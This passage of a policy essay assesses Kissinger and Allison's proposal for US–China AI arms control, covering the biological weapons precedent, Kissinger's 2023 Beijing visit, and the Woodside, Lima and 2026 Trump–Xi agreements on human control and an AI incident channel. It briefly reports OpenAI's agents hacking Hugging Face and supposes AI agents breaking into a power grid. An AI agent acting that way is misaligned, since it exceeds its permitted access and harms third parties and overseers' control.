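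The practical side is easier. The IAEA accounts for nuclear material, visits sites, monitors them remotely and takes environmental samples. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says inspectors could begin visiting data centres with existing technology, though visits take a lot of labour and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

A sweeping historical claim underlies the argument about sovereignty. Kissinger and Allison write that no great power, fearing that a competitor might use a new technology to threaten its survival, has ever "forgone developing that technology for itself". Kissinger's own career provides a test of that claim. In 1969 he recommended that Nixon order a review of chemical and biological warfare policy, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. On 25 November Kissinger signed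 the resulting order, reproduced in the Office of the Historian's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969). The United States renounced all biological weapons, limited its biological research to defence and began planning what to do with its stocks. It kept chemical weapons to deter others from using theirs.

Kissinger and Allison could reply that the United States had already developed biological weapons and did not need them to survive, since it had nuclear ones. Trager (2022) supports that reply in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, arguing that the bans on biological and chemical weapons were easier to reach because some powerful countries thought other weapons worked better. The claim holds, but only for technologies that a great power believes it cannot do without. AI as a whole is surely one of them, but a system that launches nuclear missiles without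 human approval may not be, and a government could renounce such a system without giving up AI.

The Soviet record is less encouraging. Moscow signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and ratified it in 1975, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview*. But it ran a secret biological weapons programme with 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities, according to testimony to Congress, *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (2014). Russian officials acknowledged the programme for a time in the 1990s and later denied it, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* notes. The convention had no system for monitoring compliance. Trager still thinks it did some good, because it made the weapons disreputable and scientists could not admit to working on them.

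In *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a paper from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, McNamara (2024) suggests that one power could voluntarily take a step towards safer AI and then press others to match it. He thinks the European Union is the most likely to go first. This approach suits a fast-moving technology because it avoids long negotiations. But the United States took a step of this kind when it renounced biological weapons in 1969, and the Soviet Union responded by signing a treaty and breaking it. The United States could tolerate the deception because it had other weapons. One-sided steps therefore make the most sense for measures that a country would want even if its rival cheated, such as keeping people in charge of nuclear launches.

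### Whether China would agree, and keep its word

In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) expect China to cheat on an agreement. They argue that American law would hold American companies to it while the Communist Party ignored it at home, and that any slowdown would help China because it is behind. They cite Germany's violations of the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's poor record. They also object that arms control counts and caps weapons, whereas the same AI model can write a legal brief and plan an email scam. (They say that Claude, an AI model, largely wrote the section containing this objection.) They want Washington to deny China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and talent.

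Dodge and Hochberg's point about cheating is strong, and the biological weapons case supports it. Their objection about counting has less force against Kissinger and Allison, who concede that AI is hard to count and do not propose a cap. Denying China chips also depends on knowing where the chips go, and Dodge and Hochberg describe alleged smuggling through Singapore and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services. If Washington could track chips well enough to keep them from China, it would have much of what it needs to verify a limit on them. Denial tolerates leaks better than a treaty does, because training an advanced model takes thousands of chips and a few smuggled ones make little difference. But Dodge and Hochberg give the chokepoints a half-life of five to ten years. After that, China might have its own advanced chips, with no agreement in place to limit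 them.

The chip controls are an obstacle to talks as well. *AI, arms control and the new cold war* (2023), published in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist a month after the essay appeared, judged it unlikely that Washington could win Beijing's help in stopping the spread of dangerous AI while its export controls were aimed at China. Cold War history gives some reason to doubt this, because the United States and its allies restricted technology sales to the Soviet Union for decades and still signed arms agreements with it. However, those restrictions were mostly a side issue in the nuclear talks, whereas Beijing would have strong reason to make the chip controls its first demand in talks about AI.

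Ferguson, who supports Kissinger's proposal, thinks China needs an agreement now because it is behind and fears an American cyberattack. Dodge and Hochberg agree that China's weakness makes it want a deal, but disagree with him about whether it would keep one. Precedent better supports the American officials who expected Beijing to wait until it had caught up. As Ferguson himself notes, the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up in strategic forces.

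### Two superpowers and a narrow window in 2026

The description of two AI superpowers has held up well. In June 2026 Ferguson still saw a duopoly, and noted that the most advanced model from Mistral, the leading European company, ranked 114th on one leaderboard. But "duopoly" describes who trains the best models much better than who can use them. Anyone could download DeepSeek's model of January 2025, which reportedly cost under $6 million to train. Anthropic estimated that others, including makers of free models, would match Mythos within six to eighteen months. McNamara had warned in 2024 that many AI technologies are easy to copy once somebody has paid for the innovation.

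Nuclear weapons spread slowly because enriched uranium and plutonium are hard to make. If Washington and Beijing agreed to hold back a dangerous model, they might gain a year or two before others had something similar. That would give governments and companies time to repair their defences, but Washington and Beijing would have to renew the agreement for each new generation of models.

Since 2023, the chance to act early has shrunk more than the American and Chinese lead in AI. Kissinger and Allison wanted restraints in place before countries built AI into their security, and for many military uses it is too late for that. Ferguson cites reports that American forces used AI to help choose targets in the 2026 war with Iran, though he suspects the reports exaggerate its importance. In January 2026 the US secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, announced a plan for an "AI-first" fighting force. The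 essay also called for mandatory testing at home, but the United States has a voluntary review instead. An order President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks some companies to submit powerful models to the government 30 days before release.

There is still time to agree on limits for uses of AI that armed forces have not yet adopted. In *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026) argue for agreeing on restraint before a technology takes a military form, though they admit that the timing is bad. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. A conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty later that year failed to agree on a final document, and negotiators had already cut every mention of AI from the draft.

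Shaw and colleagues hope for more progress from smaller meetings that include the companies. In April 2026, more than 100 experts from governments, universities and the AI industry met in Pacific Grove, California. The organisers later issued seven principles, including one that people must keep meaningful control over the use of nuclear weapons. Including the companies addresses their lead in AI more directly than talks between two presidents would. But the principles are not binding and don't solve the verification problem, and Shaw and colleagues concede that many of the firms driving AI do not yet regard nuclear and biological restraint as their job.

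## What came of the Beijing visit and the call for talks?

Kissinger and Allison wanted the American and Chinese presidents to discuss AI in person and then set up talks about it. Both have happened, although the talks stopped for two years and resumed in 2026 as part of trade negotiations. So far the talks have produced general commitments to keep humans in charge of weapons and a plan for an AI incident channel. Kissinger may have contributed to the first round, but there is little sign that he influenced the second.

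### Three meetings in Beijing

Kissinger went to Beijing in July 2023, less than two months after turning 100. Relations were bad. The United States had shot down a Chinese balloon in February, and the two armed forces were barely speaking. On 18 July he met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, who had refused to hold talks with the US secretary of defense, Lloyd Austin, a month earlier. The United States had sanctioned Li in 2018 over purchases of Russian arms, and Beijing wanted the sanctions lifted first. By the Chinese account, Kissinger told Li that neither country could safely treat the other as an adversary. Beijing dismissed Li that October, which ended the contact.

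On 19 July Kissinger met Wang Yi, the Communist Party's senior foreign policy official. Wang said that American policy towards China needed Kissinger's kind of diplomatic wisdom, and that nobody could contain China. This is the only one of the three meetings where the two sides are known to have discussed AI. Neither man's remarks on the subject are public.

Xi received Kissinger the next day at Villa No. 5 of the state guesthouse, where Kissinger had met Chinese leaders on his first visit in 1971. According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi said that the two countries were again at a crossroads and hoped that Kissinger would help bring relations back on track. Kissinger spoke of the Shanghai Communiqué, the 1972 statement he had helped negotiate, and of how much the one-China principle mattered to Beijing. The ministry's account does not mention AI, but it is only a summary, and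 Kissinger may well have raised the subject. He had been raising it with Chinese officials since 2019, and eight months before the meeting he had suggested what Biden should tell Xi about AI and war.

Beijing welcomed Kissinger more warmly than it did serving American officials. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen and the climate envoy John Kerry both visited that month, and neither met Xi. The Biden administration stressed that Kissinger had travelled as a private citizen and did not speak for the government. John Kirby, a White House spokesman, said it was unfortunate that a private citizen could talk to China's defence minister when the United States government could not, but that officials looked forward to hearing what Kissinger had learned.

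Some American critics thought Beijing was using Kissinger. They had a point, since Beijing gave him, at 100, the meeting with Li that it had denied to Austin, and published his remarks about the one-China principle. His consulting firm also advised companies with interests in China, which gave sceptics another reason to distrust him. However, Beijing could use the visit for its own purposes and still listen to what he said about AI. Kissinger had relied on private channels in office, and he knew that the other side had its own reasons for opening them.

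### The offer to coordinate unofficial talks

The best evidence of what Kissinger hoped to do next comes from Wang Jisi, a Chinese scholar of international relations who visited him at his New York office on 11 October 2023. After Kissinger died, Wang described the meeting in a tribute that Peking University republished from the state-run newspaper Global Times. Kissinger had fallen twice in the few days before the visit. His forearm was bandaged and he could not stand, but Wang found him quick and lively. They talked about US–China relations and the new war between Israel and Hamas.

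Kissinger told Wang that he and Allison were about to publish an article with advice for Biden and Xi's November meeting. He also suggested that the two governments and private institutions in both countries hold talks on AI and do research together to prevent its dangers. He offered to coordinate the American side of the unofficial talks.

This proposal was more practical than most of what he had said in public. An unofficial dialogue needs someone who has the participants' trust and whose reports officials will read, and few Americans could have met both conditions in Beijing as well as he did. But he was not well enough to run one for long, and he died on 29 November, seven weeks after making the offer.

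Wang's account is a tribute to a man he admired, published in a newspaper that had good reason to praise Kissinger's approach to China. But the details are specific, and the offer fits what Kissinger was writing at the time. Wang gives less support for his other claim, that American experts such as Kissinger and Allison deserve part of the credit for the agreement Biden and Xi reached in November, and he does not report that any official told him so.

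### Woodside, Geneva and Lima

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at an estate in Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed that their governments should hold talks on the risks of advanced AI and how to make it safer. They also agreed to reopen contacts between their militaries. The leaders discussed AI in person, which met the essay's first request at least in part. It is unknown whether each told the other how he personally judged the risks, as Kissinger and Allison had wanted.

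The two leaders skipped the essay's proposed next step, an advisory group of scientists and other experts, and went straight to a meeting of officials in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. An advisory group might have done better, since experts can compare test results without defending their governments' policies. But the Brookings–Tsinghua group was already doing this kind of work, and it did not prevent the complaints at Geneva.

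On 16 November 2024, two months before Biden left office, he and Xi met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* attributes the statement to the Geneva meeting. It was also an older American aim. The Pentagon's 2022 review of nuclear policy had committed the United States to keeping a human involved in such decisions, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to make the same promise.

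The Lima statement was closer to arms control than any of the essay's proposals, because it named something that neither country should do. It demanded little of either side, since neither is known to have wanted a machine that could launch nuclear weapons by itself, and there is no way to check compliance. It also does not settle harder cases. For example, an AI system could analyse radar and satellite data, conclude that an attack was under way and recommend a response. A president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept the recommendation, in which case a human would have made the decision, but with little independent judgement.

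Sun Chenghao, of Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, has suggested that other nuclear powers join the statement. He also wants Washington and Beijing to agree on detailed ways of assessing and controlling the risks of AI in nuclear command systems, because he considers a complete ban on its use there unrealistic. This second proposal resembles the reviews of warning systems that *The Age of AI* recommended. But the two governments held no formal talks about AI risks for 22 months after Lima.

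### AI joins the trade talks

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to establish a dialogue on AI between their governments. China's announcement gave no details of what it would cover. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said the aim was to keep powerful AI models from non-state actors, such as terrorists and criminals. Kissinger and Allison began their essay with a similar interest from the Cold War, keeping nuclear weapons away from others. aisafetychina reported that Bessent expected talks within four to eight weeks, but they took four months to begin.

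Chinese experts wanted a broader agenda. Xiao Qian, a colleague of Sun's at Tsinghua, thought a sweeping agreement unrealistic and recommended narrow subjects such as methods for testing AI safety and a way to communicate about incidents. She warned that one country might mistake the other's malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University also favoured such exchanges, but said that China would not accept rules the United States had written alone. She also objected to leaving global AI governance to a few technological powers. That objection would be a problem for the essay's plan, under which the countries with advanced AI programmes would negotiate first. A leading Chinese foreign policy institute took a view more compatible with the plan, arguing in an essay published during Trump's visit that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the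 world towards effective rules.

By September the American side had more reasons to talk. Heads of American AI companies were calling for the two countries to coordinate on safety standards, according to Guancha's *美财长：美方愿与中方讨论人工智能“共同风险”* (2026), which relayed an Axios report. China's foreign ministry supported cooperation but rejected the companies' calls to slow development and warned against spreading panic. The Trump administration did not want to slow down either, so the two governments agreed on this point when they began talks about AI safety.

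Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session in New York on 20 September, during a round of trade negotiations that also covered tariffs. China's commerce ministry called it the countries' first dialogue on AI under their trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Officials had already met in Geneva, so it was a first only for the trade channel.

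Afterwards Bessent said the two sides had agreed on a formal dialogue and a hotline for AI safety incidents. He wanted them to reach a common understanding of the main risks, including non-state actors and loss of control over AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own. He spoke after OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI tools, and he held OpenAI's management responsible, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*.

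Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. As it ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy noted in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (2026) that the presidents had finished their summit without a formal AI agreement. A day later, the two governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November, and set up the AI incident channel, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). They also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

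The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). It also said both leaders had agreed to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). Xinhua's announcement still used "artificial intelligence". The difference is trivial, but it is a reason for caution about agreements that only one side has described.

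The incident channel has the most obvious Cold War precedent of anything agreed since 2023. In September 1971, while Kissinger was national security adviser, the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other at once of any accidental or unauthorised event that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Such a promise needs little trust because a government that has lost control of a weapon wants its rival to know that it is not attacking. Likewise, if an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid, Washington would want to tell Beijing quickly that it had not ordered an attack.

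Beijing would still have to believe the message, which would be hard if American intelligence agencies used similar agents. Someone would also have to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from Austin after the balloon was shot down, although the two countries had a line for such calls. The 1971 agreement at least described which events called for a warning. Neither government had said by mid-November who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

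### What the presidents agreed in Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November 2026, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. Bessent had said beforehand that the occasion would advance the new dialogue. He expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep humans in control of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Comparing test methods is close to what Kissinger and Allison proposed when they asked Biden and Xi each to explain how his country was preventing catastrophic uses. It would also help with any later agreement on testing, because the two countries would first need to agree on what counts as passing a test.

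The presidents talked for about an hour. It is unclear whether officials also held the separate round of the AI dialogue due that month, or what they decided if they did. The main result on AI emerged the next day in a television interview with Bessent. He said Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

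The US and Chinese navies both have guns that can shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a human would be too slow. A rule that covered every military decision would forbid this automatic use, which neither navy is likely to accept. A rule that covered only major operations would allow it, but someone would have to define "major". A small automatic action, such as a drone firing on a patrol boat, could start the kind of fast-moving crisis Kissinger feared without counting as a major operation.

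China's account is more general. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported Xi as saying that the two countries should work together against AI safety risks and ensure that AI always stays under human control. It did not mention an agreement about military decisions. Xi's words are compatible with Bessent's, and the Chinese summary may have left the agreement out. But both governments endorsed the nuclear weapons commitment at Lima, while the evidence for the broader commitment made in Shenzhen is mainly an American official's description. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, pointed out that more than a week later neither side had explained how the broader commitment would work.

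The commitment could still matter because it extends the idea behind the Lima statement from nuclear weapons to conventional forces, where both countries are actually adopting AI. It may also give officers on either side an argument for keeping a human check in a new system when their colleagues want speed. But it does not give either country a way to verify the other's compliance.

Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent insisted that competition would not affect the agreement on military AI. However, the talks remain tied to trade, and the truce in the two countries' tariff dispute runs only until 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Placing AI under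 Bessent and He gives the talks senior officials who meet often and report to their presidents. But a quarrel over tariffs could interrupt these talks more easily than it could interrupt the work of a standing group of scientists.

Trump and Xi expected to meet again in Miami in December. Their governments had partly met the essay's call for formal negotiations by holding a dialogue and naming some shared risks. They had not announced an advisory group like the one Kissinger and Allison described, or begun to negotiate an international agency. Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

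### How much credit does Kissinger deserve?

The strongest evidence for Kissinger's influence is the timing of the Woodside agreement. He and Allison published an essay advising Biden and Xi to discuss AI, and the two presidents did so a month later. Kissinger had seen Xi that summer, and American officials had said they wanted to hear about the trip. Someone preparing for the summit had very likely read the essay.

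But both governments were already taking up international AI governance. Xi announced a Chinese initiative on it on 18 October 2023, and on 1 November the United States and China both signed a declaration on AI risks at a summit in Britain. ChatGPT had also made AI a subject for heads of government. AI would have been an obvious topic when Biden and Xi met, even if Kissinger had written nothing.

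Others had also done more of the patient work. Experts from Brookings and Tsinghua had been meeting for four years when the essay appeared. Tsinghua's side of those talks is based at the centre where Sun and Xiao work, and Xiao publicly recommended a way to communicate about AI incidents four months before the governments agreed to create one. The governments may not have got the idea from her, since it is fairly obvious and has a long Cold War history. But she and her colleagues were still there to press for it in 2026. Brookings was too, and that October it held a discussion on practical ways to run the new dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

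On nuclear weapons, the clearest link to Kissinger's circle is Eric Schmidt. In March 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which he chaired, recommended that the United States declare that only humans may authorise the use of nuclear weapons and press China and Russia to do the same. The Pentagon's 2022 policy and the Lima statement took much the same position. Kissinger and Schmidt were writing *The Age of AI* together around that time, so Kissinger may have contributed to the idea, but the commission, unlike the book, had a direct route into government policy.

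Kissinger's influence is hardest to see in 2026. Bessent explained the talks by citing runaway agents and the spread of powerful models, and the Chinese institute that urged cooperation during Trump's visit pointed to Anthropic's Mythos. Officials could see these dangers for themselves. Kissinger had predicted that AI would give the two countries a common interest in restraint, and events have supported that prediction. But his warnings had been in print throughout the two years when the governments held no talks, and the main change in 2026 was in the technology.
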